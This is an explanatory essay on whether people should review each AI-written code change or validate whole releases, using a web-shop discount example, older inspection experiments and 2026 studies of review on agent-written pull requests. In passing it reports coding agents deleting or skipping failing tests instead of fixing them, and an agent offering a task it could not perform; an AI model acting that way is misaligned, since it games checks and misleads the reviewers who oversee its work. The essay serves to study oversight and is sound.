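# Human review of AI-written code: checking each change or checking the whole release

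## How a code change reaches users, and where people can check it

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before it joins the project's shared code. The practice descends from the formal inspections that Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976, which were structured meetings with a fixed role for each participant. Most teams now use a lighter version, in which a colleague reads one change on a screen and leaves comments. In testing, the other long-standing check, people or machines run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. Both practices developed when people wrote all the code. Coding agents are AI systems that read and edit code, run commands and tests, and repeat these steps until a task is finished. They now write changes faster than people can read them, so organisations have to choose where human attention is most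 useful.

People can check a code change at two main points, which reveal different faults. In change-level review, a person (unless otherwise noted) examines one proposed change. Release-level validation, done before or during delivery, tests whether the assembled software does what it should.

### A discount, from request to merge

Suppose the marketing manager of an online kitchenware shop wants to give customers 10 per cent off when they spend £50. An engineer turns this into a specification, a written statement of the behaviour wanted, and has to settle details the request left open. The engineer decides that the discount applies to goods worth £50 or more, excluding gift cards and delivery, and can't be combined with a voucher code. Anyone checking at this stage can see only what the change is meant to do, but it is a good time to check. Tannenbaum points out in *Continuous Integration*,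 a chapter of Google's book on software engineering, that the cost of a bug rises steeply the later someone finds it. At this stage someone might notice, for example, that most of the shop's customers already spend £50, so the discount may be unnecessary.

The engineer hands the specification to a coding agent. The agent's large language model calls tools that read files, edit them and run tests, then checks the results and tries again until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The instruction can also set limits. In a sample by the software engineer Addy Osmani, the agent must implement only the stated acceptance criteria (the conditions that finished work has to meet), leave billing code and existing test assertions alone, and run the project's checks. It must then list the remaining risks and any decisions left for a person, and it may not merge its own work.

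The AI returns a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that people and machines can check before it joins the shared codebase. GitHub's *About pull requests* lists its contents as a description and discussion, the history of the work, the results of automated checks, and the changed lines, known as the diff. For the discount, the diff might be forty lines long, with a pricing rule and a few tests.

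Reading those lines can expose a mistake that running them does not. Say the agent wrote "more than 50" where the specification has "50 or more". The agent's own tests use baskets of £40 and £60, so they pass despite the error. A reviewer who has the specification can spot the wrong comparison in seconds, but one without it has to guess the intent. GitHub's guide to reviewing AI-generated code therefore tells reviewers to ask whether the code solves the right problem and follows the project's conventions. It also tells them to check that any new packages exist, and to look for failing tests that the agent deleted or skipped instead of fixing.

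Code that the agent didn't change is much harder to check from a diff. In this shop, the refund code is in another file and pays back the full list price. A customer fills a £60 basket, pays £54, returns everything and receives £60. No line in the diff is wrong. A reviewer who remembers the refund code may catch the problem, but one who joined last month probably won't. An AI reviewer is an AI system that examines a change and comments on it, approves it or blocks it. In principle, it has an advantage here. Monperrus (2026) points out in *The End of Code Review* that an agent can hold the full file, the tests and the project's history in view while a person reads the diff.

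Meanwhile, continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests the code whenever it changes. At this stage it usually runs only part of the test suite, the project's collection of automated tests. CI is good at finding regressions, things that worked before a change and no longer do. Tannenbaum's rule of thumb is to run only fast, reliable tests before the merge, because engineers have to wait for the results and tests that fail at random waste time. Most of the tests run at this stage are unit tests, which check one small piece of code in isolation.

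The change then needs approval, and rules on who can give it vary. At Google, another engineer must agree that the code is correct and understandable, an owner of that part of the codebase must accept it, and someone certified in the programming language must approve its style. One reviewer often fills all three roles, and an author who is both an owner and certified in the language needs only another engineer's agreement. Once approved, the change is merged, or added to the shared codebase.

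### From merge to customers

The same afternoon, another engineer merges a change that stores the shop's prices in pence instead of pounds. She has updated every file that used a price, but the discount rule was not yet in the codebase when she looked. Once both changes are merged, the rule compares a price in pence with 50, and a 60p teaspoon gets a discount. Two careful reviewers could have approved these changes without making a mistake. Tannenbaum calls this a mid-air collision, and at Google's scale it happens most days.

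One defence is a merge queue, which tests each change together with the latest shared code and the changes ahead of it in line, as GitHub's *Managing a merge queue* explains. Whether a queue helps the web shop depends on the tests it runs. The agent's unit tests give the rule the numbers 40 and 60 directly, so they still pass, but a test that put a real teaspoon in a real basket would fail. Graves, in *Larger Testing*, compares unit tests to problems in theoretical physics, which are set in a vacuum, away from real-world complications. If someone notices the fault after the merge, the usual remedy is a revert, which removes the change from the codebase.

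The discount next becomes part of a release, a version of the whole software that the shop delivers to users. A release usually contains many merged changes. An automated process first assembles a release candidate from code, configuration and other components. The candidate then moves through a series of test environments, where larger tests run and people often try it by hand. These checks examine how the software behaves, so a tester can notice an error without knowing which file caused it. A tester who buys a teaspoon sees the wrong price, and one who buys and returns £60 of saucepans sees the wrong refund.

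But testing covers only the purchases somebody thought to try. It will miss the boundary mistake unless a test basket comes to exactly £50. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", because a program has far too many possible inputs to test them all. The problem is worse in larger systems. Graves observes that each added service multiplies the routes through the system, and tests that span several teams' code tend to be slow, break for unrelated reasons and lack a clear owner, so they decay.

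The test environment may also differ from the real one. For example, the live shop might have a Swedish storefront whose settings file gives prices in kronor, while the test environment lacks that file. A threshold of 50 would then mean 50 kronor in the live shop, around £4, and nearly every Swedish order would qualify. Such problems are common. Graves names configuration changes as the leading cause of Google's major outages. A fault that passes every check and reaches users is called an escaped defect.

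In a gradual rollout, a team limits the damage a faulty release can do by sending it to a small share of users first and widening that share if measurements stay normal. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the part of the service that receives the new version the canary and the remainder the control. In its example, a version that fails 20 per cent of the requests it receives would fail 20 per cent of all requests if sent to everyone at once, but only 1 per cent (0.20 × 0.05) if sent to 5 per cent of traffic. The smaller share reduces the blast radius, which is how many users or systems a fault can harm before it stops. If the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's, software can pause the rollout, alert a person, or perform a rollback. A rollback returns the running system to an earlier version, but the faulty code stays in the codebase until somebody reverts it.

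Monitoring can miss the discount fault too. Google recommends choosing at most about a dozen measurements that track problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. Swedish customers who pay too little see no failures, and their pages load quickly. The shop detects the fault only if someone chose to watch a figure like the average discount per order and the canary includes enough Swedish shoppers, and runs long enough, to change that figure. A long canary is awkward for a team that releases twenty times a day. Even if the team rolls back the release, the shop does not recover the money it has already given away.

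### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People can check whether the discount is the right thing to build, whether the code does what the specification asks, and whether the whole shop still works. Passing one of these checks doesn't mean the change will pass the others. Barry Boehm drew part of this distinction in 1984, and lecture slides from UC Irvine summarize it as two questions, "Am I building the product right?" for verification and "Am I building the right product?" for validation. In NASA's software handbook, validation likewise means checking that a team has defined the right behaviours. The whole system needs a separate check because, in the refund fault, the shop wanted the rule and the agent wrote what the specification asked for, but the shop still lost money.

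Software can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing. If a shop's specification calls for an unwise discount, passing tests only confirm that the code applies it. If a coding agent misreads the specification and writes both the discount rule and the tests from that misreading, the tests will pass even though both are wrong. One protection against such a misreading is a held-out scenario, which is a test of user-visible behaviour that the agent cannot read or edit. It checks the code against someone else's understanding of the request. For the shop, it could be as simple as "a customer with £50 of saucepans pays £45".

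Release-level validation, despite its name, mostly shows whether the software does what people specified and whether its parts still work together. People have to judge whether the discount was a good idea, either from the request beforehand or from the sales figures afterwards. A reviewer can also question the discount if the pull request explains its purpose, but by then the code has already been written.

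### What review is for besides finding faults

Google considers making changes understandable to other engineers, now and as the codebase grows, a greater benefit of review than checking correctness. The engineer who reviews the discount rule in March may have to change it in November, when she will find any confusing code even harder to follow. Review also keeps the design consistent. For example, an agent might write a second routine for rounding prices. Both routines would work at first, but someone would eventually fix one and forget the other. The review discussion also leaves a record, which an accountant could consult to find out why vouchers and the discount don't combine.

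Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that review has also been a way for teams to spread architectural understanding and for junior engineers to see how experienced ones think. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, use practitioners' blogs and forum posts to build a theory in which a team comes to own a change by reviewing it attentively. On that account, many people can approve changes to a codebase without anyone knowing it well.

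Review also makes a named person accountable for the change. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* traces this to the merge button of 2008, which required another developer's approval. Osmani (2026) writes in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* that tests and manual checks provide the evidence that code works, while review deals with risk, intent and accountability. When an agent writes the code, the approver may be the only person who has read it.

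Teams can serve these purposes without reading every change. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations and updated documentation at each merge. He concedes that teams would lose informal conversation, which he would replace with pair programming and mentoring. Thoughtworks' *The code review is dead... long live the code review* suggests that teams meet occasionally to read agent-written code together, to understand the system rather than to find bugs. These are reasonable substitutes, but they are easier to skip than a required approval, which at least puts the change in front of someone.

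### The dispute, and the place of people in each answer

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate between those who want people involved at every step of review and those who see human review as the bottleneck. The strongest arguments for checking each change are that a reviewer can spot a wrong comparison that no test exercises, can object to a design before other code depends on it, and can be held responsible for the decision afterwards. The security foundation OWASP and Debian, which produces a widely used version of Linux, require human review of every pull request for security and responsibility. The strongest arguments for moving human effort to the release are that many serious faults appear only when the parts run together, and that a good test can check every later version, while reading a diff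 checks only that change. Monperrus adds that agent-written code looks plausible even when it is wrong, so hurried reviewers approve it because the tests pass, and the review queue grows without providing real assurance. The choice therefore depends largely on what reviewers under time pressure still find that good tests would miss.

Where a check happens is a separate decision from whether a person or a machine performs it. An AI reviewer can approve every pull request with no person involved, and a person can try out every release by hand. In the web shop, the marketing manager and the engineer could write the held-out scenarios, a tester could place orders on the release candidate, and the finance director could set the average discount at which the rollout must stop. A named release manager could then decide whether to go beyond the first 5 per cent of customers. Even where computers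 perform each step of delivery, people design the sequence. Google's *Release Engineering* describes a job devoted to defining it.

Several proposals would have people read less code but still keep them involved at certain points. Thoughtworks wants senior engineers to set the limits within which agents work and to step in when an agent breaks one. Monperrus reserves human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person bears legal responsibility. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen credit careful human inspection with keeping code quality steady so far at CloudKitchens, a food-delivery kitchen company, and present gradual rollout as a lighter safeguard for when AI writes more of the code. Under any of these arrangements, a release manager may approve sixty changes she has not read. Her approval is then about as reliable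 as the scenarios and measurements behind it, which someone has to keep up to date.

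## Experiments comparing code reading with testing before AI

Decades before coding agents existed, researchers began comparing the faults people find by reading code with those they find by testing it. The results are mixed, and some of the best-known figures come from studies that measured something else.

### Fagan's inspections at IBM

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) described IBM's inspection procedure. A team inspected a program's detailed design before coding began, then inspected the code after it compiled cleanly but before testing. Four people was a good size for the team: the program's designer, its coder, its tester and a moderator, preferably a programmer from an unrelated project, who ran the inspection.

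An inspection had five steps. The first was an overview of the program for the team, which code inspections could skip. Each member then prepared alone, using checklists and a ranked list of the errors found most often in recent inspections. At the meeting, one member (usually the coder) explained the material in his own words, covering every piece of logic and following every branch at least once, while the others interrupted with questions. The moderator recorded each error with its type and severity, and the team moved on without discussing how to fix it. During rework, the designer or coder corrected the errors. During follow-up, the moderator checked that every problem was resolved. If the corrections had changed more than 5 per cent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

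Code inspection was slow. For operating-system code, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting, and advised stopping after two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. At those rates, four people would spend nearly 60 person-hours on 1,000 lines before correcting any errors.

Fagan reported results from the insurer Aetna, where two programmers wrote a business application of 4,439 statements. Inspections found 82 per cent of its known errors and testing found the rest. No further errors appeared in the acceptance test or in six months of use. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, while Aetna's estimating software had predicted 62. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Inspected code also had 38 per cent fewer errors in later testing than code from walk-throughs, which are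 looser meetings led by the code's author.

The 82 per cent combines design and code inspections, so it isn't a detection rate for reading code alone. The inspections also came before testing. Tests might have caught many of the same errors if they had run first, but Fagan's figures can't show how many. He cautioned that the IBM results depended on many factors and did not represent every situation.

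### Basili and Selby's experiment

A fairer comparison gives people the same faulty programs and has some read the code while others run it. Basili and Selby did this with 74 people in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985; published in a journal in 1987). The participants were 42 University of Maryland students and 32 professionals with an average of ten years' experience who worked at NASA or one of its contractors.

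The four programs formatted text, plotted points, handled lists of numbers and maintained a database of publications. They ran from 145 to 365 lines and held 34 faults in all. At least 19 of these were mistakes that programmers had made while writing the software, and researchers had planted some of the others. Each participant used three methods, each on a different program:

- In code reading, participants had the specification and the source code but could not run the program. They worked out what each small piece did, combined the pieces into an account of the whole, and compared that account with the specification.
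- In functional testing, participants had the specification and could run the program, but could not see its code. They chose inputs to represent each kind of case and the boundaries between cases, such as a basket of exactly £50 in the web shop.
- In structural testing, participants read the code and wrote tests meant to execute every statement. They received the specification only afterwards, to judge whether the outputs were right.

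Among the professionals, code readers found the most faults, averaging 5.1 per program against 4.5 for functional testers and 3.3 for structural testers. They also worked faster, finding 3.3 faults an hour against 1.8 for either kind of tester. The students' results were less clear. In the larger student group, reading and functional testing did about equally well and structural testing did worse. In the smaller group, no method was significantly better than another. Averaged over all 74 people, the detection rates were as follows:

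| Faults | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 54% | 55% | 41% |
| Missing code | 56% | 61% | 39% |
| Interface faults | 47% | 31% | 25% |
| Control faults | 43% | 67% | 49% |

Interface faults arise when one part of a program relies on a wrong assumption about something outside it. The database program, for example, treated the key "ZZZ" as the end of its input, so it ignored a genuine record with that key and every record after it. A tester would have to think of trying ZZZ, but a reader can see the key in the code. Control faults make a program follow the wrong path. When a user tried to add a record that already existed, the same program overwrote the old record instead of rejecting the new one. A tester who tries this case, which the specification describes, will see the error.

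The testers' inputs made 68 per cent of the faults visible in the output, but the testers noticed only 70 per cent of those. Their tests executed 97 per cent of the programs' statements on average, but this coverage did not correlate with the number of faults they found. Readers' estimates of the share of faults they had found correlated closely with the true share, while functional testers' estimates were unrelated to it. The professionals nonetheless preferred functional testing because they believed it was the most effective.

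The experiment doesn't show how well either method would work on a large system. The programs were tiny, and their lack of comments made the readers' job harder. The readers applied a demanding technique to a whole program with its specification beside them, unlike a reviewer who quickly skims a diff. The testers worked by hand for a few hours, without a test suite built up over years. None of the faults were in the specification.

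Other experiments ranked the methods differently. Basili and Selby note that an earlier study by William Hetzel found code reading inferior to functional testing, while one by Glenford Myers found the methods equally effective and reviews less cost-effective. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (1997), Roper, Wood and Miller repeated the comparison with 47 students and small C programs. The three methods did about equally well, and the best one depended on the program and its faults, but combining methods was consistently much more effective than using any one alone. In *Detection or isolation of defects*, testers who could see the code detected significantly more defects than inspectors did. Inspectors traced a larger share of the defects they detected to the underlying mistake, and the two groups again found different defects.

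Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) reviewed ten experiments and two case studies in *What do we know about defect detection methods* and called the results somewhat inconclusive. They recommended inspection for requirements and designs and testing for code, though they too thought the methods might complement each other.

### Why the overlap between checks matters

A second check is useful only if it finds faults that the first one misses. Suppose a program has 100 faults, and that review alone would find 30 of them and testing alone would find 60. Subtracting both numbers from 100 counts the shared faults twice, so they have to go back in:

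escaped faults = 100 − 30 − 60 + faults that both checks find

If the checks are independent, review is equally likely to find a fault whether or not testing finds it. Review then finds 30 per cent of the 60 faults that testing finds, which is 18, and 28 faults escape (the product of the two miss rates is 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28). If review finds only faults that testing also finds, the overlap is 30 and 40 faults escape, as many as with testing alone. If the checks find no faults in common, 10 escape.

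So for a team that already tests, the same review, with a 30 per cent detection rate, could prevent 30 escaped defects, 12, or none. In the independent case, the team could drop review and still let only 28 faults escape if it improved its tests to find 72 of the 100.

Real checks are unlikely to be exactly independent. Some faults are obvious to anyone who looks, which increases the overlap between checks. Different methods also suit different faults, as with the interface and control faults in Basili and Selby's experiment, which reduces the overlap. Roper and colleagues found a gain from combining methods, so the overlap in their programs wasn't complete, but this doesn't show that the checks were independent. The overlap can also change over time. Once someone writes a test with a £50 basket, a reviewer who spots the web shop's wrong comparison no longer adds anything.

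### Lighter review at Microsoft

To use this calculation today, a team would need to know what share of faults modern review finds. Fagan's figures are a poor substitute because most teams gave up his meetings. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the change to Lawrence Votta's finding in the 1990s that reviewers discovered most defects while preparing alone, which made the meeting seem hard to justify. Open-source projects, whose contributors could rarely meet, were already reviewing changes by email. Companies later built tools for this kind of review. It usually has no moderator or assigned roles, and nobody talks the team through every branch of the code.

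Bacchelli and Bird studied this lighter practice at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They watched and interviewed 17 employees, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing, ranked first by 44 per cent of the programmers. But only 14 per cent of the comments were about defects, mostly small logical errors such as a wrong condition. Another 29 per cent were about improving the code, for example by making it more readable or deleting unused parts. The sample included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out any defect that a reviewer reported in one comment and the author fixed without replying.

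Bacchelli and Bird's explanation was that reviewers struggled to understand the changes. Programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, and 91 per cent said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. Reviewers who knew the files left deeper comments and found subtler problems. When the written description wasn't enough, reviewers went to ask the author in person 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

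*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015), a short summary of a talk about Microsoft's experience, argues that reviews often miss functional problems serious enough to block a change, which is a narrower claim than its title. The main evidence is that about 15 per cent of reviewers' comments indicated a possible defect, while at least half concerned long-term maintainability.

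That figure is a share of comments, which can't be converted into a share of defects. If 15 of 100 review comments identify real defects, review found three quarters of the defects if the code had 20, but only a tenth if it had 150. The paper doesn't report how many defects the code contained, and it doesn't compare review with testing. Monperrus cites it for the claim that reviewers miss deep errors in logic, but it is therefore weak support for that claim.

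The paper is more useful for showing when review works. Code authors judged 33 per cent of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67 per cent by the reviewer's third review of it. Comments also became less useful as changes grew, noticeably so from about 20 files upwards. The typical review took about 24 hours to collect its approvals, so Czerwonka and colleagues questioned whether every change should be reviewed in the same way.

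### What carries over to code written by AI

Using both methods probably still makes sense when AI writes the code. A wrong assumption about another part of the program can still be easier to see in the code, and a wrong path can still be easier to trigger by running the program. Basili and Selby's results also suggest a risk in tests that an agent derives from its own code. Their structural testers derived tests from the code and did worst at finding missing code, presumably because no test can execute a statement that nobody wrote. Testers who worked only from the specification did much better, which favours held-out scenarios that someone writes from the request.

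Testing has also improved in one respect since the 1980s. People then overlooked nearly a third of the faults visible in their own test output. An automated test compares the result with a stated answer every time, though that answer still has to be right.

Review may have lost more in the move to AI-written code. Fagan's inspectors found errors while the coder explained the program, and Microsoft's reviewers could walk over and ask why the author had made a change. A coding agent can write an explanation on request, but the engineer who submits its work may not know whether that explanation is true. Kamalı and colleagues cite evidence that AI-generated contributions need more rounds of review than human-written ones, though that doesn't show that missing explanations are the cause.

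Size is also a problem where agents produce larger changes than people did. At Fagan's meeting rate, inspecting a 3,000-line change would take 20 hours, which is a full working week at his limit of two two-hour sessions a day, not counting preparation. Reviewing it in an afternoon is quite different from the inspections Fagan measured.

The faults that reach the reviewer may also differ. The agent has usually repaired the faults its tests exposed, so many of the easy ones are already gone. Basili and Selby's readers started with programs that still contained all their faults. The 54 per cent they found is therefore a poor guide to the share of remaining faults a reviewer would find.

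## How people review pull requests written by AI agents

People who doubt the value of human review of agents' work may mean that nobody reviews the changes, that reviewers barely look at them, or that reviewers look and still miss the faults. Each claim needs different evidence. GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, records who commented on a pull request, which helps to show whether anyone reviewed it. Researchers need some measure of effort to judge how closely reviewers looked, and a list of the faults in the code, which they rarely have, to judge what reviewers missed.

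### Whether anyone reviews the changes

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found that 61 per cent had no recorded review. AI reviewers alone had commented on another 23 per cent, and a person had taken part in reviewing the remaining 16 per cent. The sample came from AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests labelled by whether an agent or a person wrote them. It included only projects with at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like.

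The 61 per cent looks like neglect of agents' work, but plenty of human-written pull requests get no review either. Duma and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds within the same repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). They had to clean the data first, because some of the supposedly human authors were bots. They searched for account names with a bot tag and for descriptions that mentioned tools such as Copilot, Claude or Devin, inspected the matches by hand, and removed 1,044 pull requests from the human group. They also took out more than a thousand review comments that automated accounts had posted under ordinary user names. This left 9,616 agent-written and 5,574 human-written pull requests, which divide as follows:

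| Recorded review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In these projects, a person took part in about 30 per cent of the agent-written pull requests and 31 per cent of the human-written ones. The high overall figure comes mostly from the other repositories, for which there were no human-written pull requests to compare. About 74 per cent of the agent-written pull requests there had no recorded review. This may be because some of those projects have only one developer, who runs the agent and merges the result, but Duma and colleagues didn't investigate the reason.

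The bigger difference was in who did the reviewing. Among pull requests that received any review, people alone reviewed 25 per cent of the human-written ones but only 8 per cent of the agent-written ones. Instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, made up 26 per cent of people's comments on agent-written changes, against 2 per cent on human-written changes. Such an instruction doesn't always show that the person read the change carefully. Someone who tells the web shop's agent to exclude gift cards from the £50 has understood the rule, but someone who tells it to rerun the tests might do so without opening the diff.

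Duma and colleagues used simple text rules to sort the comments. A comment counted as an instruction if it had an agent's name beside a verb such as "fix" or "rebase", as automation if it contained a command to the CI system, and otherwise as human review. When they checked 800 comments by hand, the rules had classified 96.5 per cent of them correctly. But the human review category includes remarks such as "thanks", "done" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me"), because the team could not reliably separate them from real criticism. For agent-written changes, 66 per cent of human comments fell into this category, so that figure can't show how often anyone assessed the code.

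The records also miss reviews that leave no comment, as when a maintainer (someone who looks after the project) reads a diff, finds nothing wrong and merges it. Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if somebody had approved it. They also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, and they studied only public projects, whereas a company may require an approval before every merge. The data therefore show only that most agent-written pull requests in these projects carry no sign that a person examined them. Where a comparison is possible, the same is true of most human-written ones.

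*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for caution about relying on AI review alone. First, in 94 per cent of the 928 review conversations it found that an AI reviewer had opened on agent-written code, the reviewer was the same agent that had written the code, and it may repeat its original misreading. Second, developers adopted only 16.6 per cent of the specific code edits that AI reviewers proposed, compared with 56.5 per cent of those from people. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 of the unadopted AI suggestions and judged 29 per cent of them to be wrong. In another 24 per cent, the developer had fixed the problem in a different way, so the suggestions that developers didn't adopt were not necessarily useless.

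### How closely people look

One way to test whether reviewers are becoming careless is to follow the same people over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Habituation at the Gate* for 400 people in AIDev who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during roughly seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent of reviews in the early part of each person's history to 36.8 per cent in the later part. Both figures are low because most reviews left comments without approving the change or asking for a new version. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent became less so.

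The reviewers also left 22 per cent fewer comments on particular lines of code, down from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Over the same span, the typical wait for a review after a pull request was opened grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think the pull requests were sitting in longer queues, since more careful reading would probably have produced more comments.

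Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that people who have approved many harmless changes stop checking properly. The agents may instead have improved, since all of those compared were updated that year. The researchers had no measure of code quality, so they looked for indirect signs. The pull requests weren't getting smaller. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written changes in the same repositories fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. Approval also rose with the number of agent-written changes a person had reviewed and hardly at all with the date, which counts against better agents being the whole explanation. But a typical reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

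Yu and colleagues put most weight on another result, that reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). This is weaker evidence of careless review than it seems, because a reviewer who wants changes has to say what they are, while one who approves can say nothing. Approvals and comments would tend to move in opposite directions even if everyone read as carefully as before. Better code would have the same effect, since reviewers would find fewer problems. The study shows that people left fewer signs of scrutiny as they gained experience with agents, but it is unknown whether they missed more problems as a result.

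Zhong and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. In 278,790 conversations about particular blocks of code, taken from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025, people's reviews of agent-written code ran to 11.8 per cent more rounds than their reviews of human-written code. The difference is small in absolute terms, because the average conversation about human-written code had 1.76 comments, and 11.8 per cent more is just under two. The large total is also a little misleading, since only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3 per cent, involved a person reviewing an agent's code.

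More rounds do not necessarily mean that reviewers find more faults. The count includes the agent's own replies, and two thirds of these conversations continued after the reviewer's opening comments because the agent joined in. In one exchange of 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so, then said it couldn't create pull requests, and the reviewer complained that it should have said so before offering. Turns like these take up a reviewer's time without testing the code. Even a useful discussion of one fault doesn't show whether reviewers missed others, and Zhong and colleagues had no record of missed faults.

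The content of people's comments to agents is more informative than the length of their conversations. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to sort each conversation's opening comment by purpose, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 383. Questions meant to understand the change made up 31 per cent of reviewers' opening comments on human-written code and 17 per cent on agent-written code. Comments that proposed an edit without asking anything or naming a weakness made up 12 per cent on human-written code and 33 per cent on agent-written code, which fits the instructions that Duma and colleagues counted. Asking agents fewer questions may be sensible, as an agent's account of its reasons may not be very useful. But a question such as "why doesn't this touch the refund code?" can expose a wrong assumption, and the Microsoft reviewers whom Bacchelli and Bird studied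 relied on asking authors when they couldn't follow a change.

Reviewers' comments also led to fewer immediate repairs when agents wrote the code. The opening comment led to a related code change, with no further discussion, in 47.6 per cent of conversations about human-written code and 17.5 per cent of those about agent-written code. Most of that gap exists because conversations about agent-written code more often continued past the opening comment. Among conversations that ended there, about half led to a change in each group.

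### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes than with changes written by people. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in October, collected 239 usable responses from 31 countries. The team emailed reviewers from AIDev projects and developers from other established open-source projects, and also advertised on LinkedIn. Nearly half of respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. Each person answered matching questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

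About 53 per cent had high or very high initial trust in human-written code, and 16 per cent had that much trust in AI-written code. Their reported habits differed too:

| Reported practice | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if part of it stays uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
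| Runs or inspects tests to check difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrites some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Asks the author, or the person who prompted the AI, to clarify | 70.9% | 50.0% |

Reviewers run and inspect tests more when code is AI-written, but fewer treat them as the main reason to approve. These answers are compatible because tests that may share the agent's misreading are worth running but aren't enough to justify approval. Among respondents who found AI-written changes harder to approve, 41 per cent blamed missing knowledge of the project, the most common reason, and another 29 per cent mentioned code that looks right but isn't.

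Reviewers reported using about three methods to check difficult logic, whether a person or an AI wrote it, so they were substituting some checks for others. They also ranked eight review activities by the time they took. Running the code ranked higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, while understanding the author's intent and writing feedback ranked lower. This matters for the choice between checking each change and checking the whole release, because reviewers who run an agent's code are already testing its behaviour, but by hand and one change at a time. Automated tests could do much of that work instead. Reasoning through the critical cases is harder to automate, and it ranked near the top for both AI-written and human-written code.

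The survey responses describe what people believe they do. The question about human-written code always came before the one about AI, on the same page, which may have encouraged respondents to exaggerate the contrast. The survey is also hard to reconcile with the records that Yu and colleagues analysed. By June 2025, reviewers were approving agent-written changes about 10 percentage points more often than human-written ones in the same repositories. People may give agents easier tasks, or the survey may have reached unusually careful reviewers a year later. Reviewers may also intend to be strict but fail to be when the queue is long.

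### Who pays for the review

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 239 people's answers about their workload. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 78 per cent had seen an increase in the number needing review, and 58 per cent called the increase moderate or significant. A quarter said low-effort AI submissions from newcomers were a major problem. The survey didn't measure hours, so it doesn't show how much extra time reviewers spend.

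One respondent objected to a change that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". This happens because an agent can produce a tidy diff, a fluent description and passing tests for someone who doesn't understand the change. Suppose a newcomer to the web shop's project submits the discount rule and can't say why it excludes delivery charges. The reviewer must find the original request, work out which cases matter and decide whether the tests cover them. A careful author would have done most of this before asking for a review. Rahman and colleagues call the work shifted to the reviewer "reviewability debt".

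The difference remained even when changes had passed the automated checks (CI). The survey asked how willing people were to accept such changes without further explanation. For a refactor, which reorganises code and is meant to leave its behaviour unchanged, 52 per cent were likely to accept a person's work and 20 per cent an AI's, the largest gap among eight kinds of change. For security-sensitive code, only 8 per cent were likely to accept a person's work and 5 per cent an AI's. The question about AI changes also mentioned explanation from a human, so the gaps may overstate the effect of AI authorship.

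Many reviewers decide which changes deserve their attention. Two thirds required AI-written changes to pass their tests before review, and 57 per cent wanted a clear description. Vague, generic descriptions led 65 per cent to postpone or skip a review, and about half did the same with very large changes that the author had not split up. When asked in the survey for one new team rule, some respondents suggested limiting how many AI-written pull requests a contributor could have open at once. Others wanted evidence suited to the risk, such as a rollback plan for a database change.

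Some of these habits protect reviewers but reduce teaching. In written answers, respondents said they had replaced long educational comments with a short checklist when a pull request looked like unedited AI output. Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about effort, 57 per cent said they put more into a review when the author had visibly worked on the change, and 45 per cent described reviewing prompt-only submissions as more like an audit. When AI writes most of the code, a team can therefore lose some of the shared understanding that review used to provide, even if it requires a review of every change.

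### Whether people find the faults

Reviewers do find some faults in agents' code. Zhong and colleagues recorded many comments about defects, more than half of which concerned what the code did. As with the Microsoft figures, though, we can't tell from a count of comments what share of faults reviewers catch. Measuring that requires an experiment in which the researchers know what is wrong with the code.

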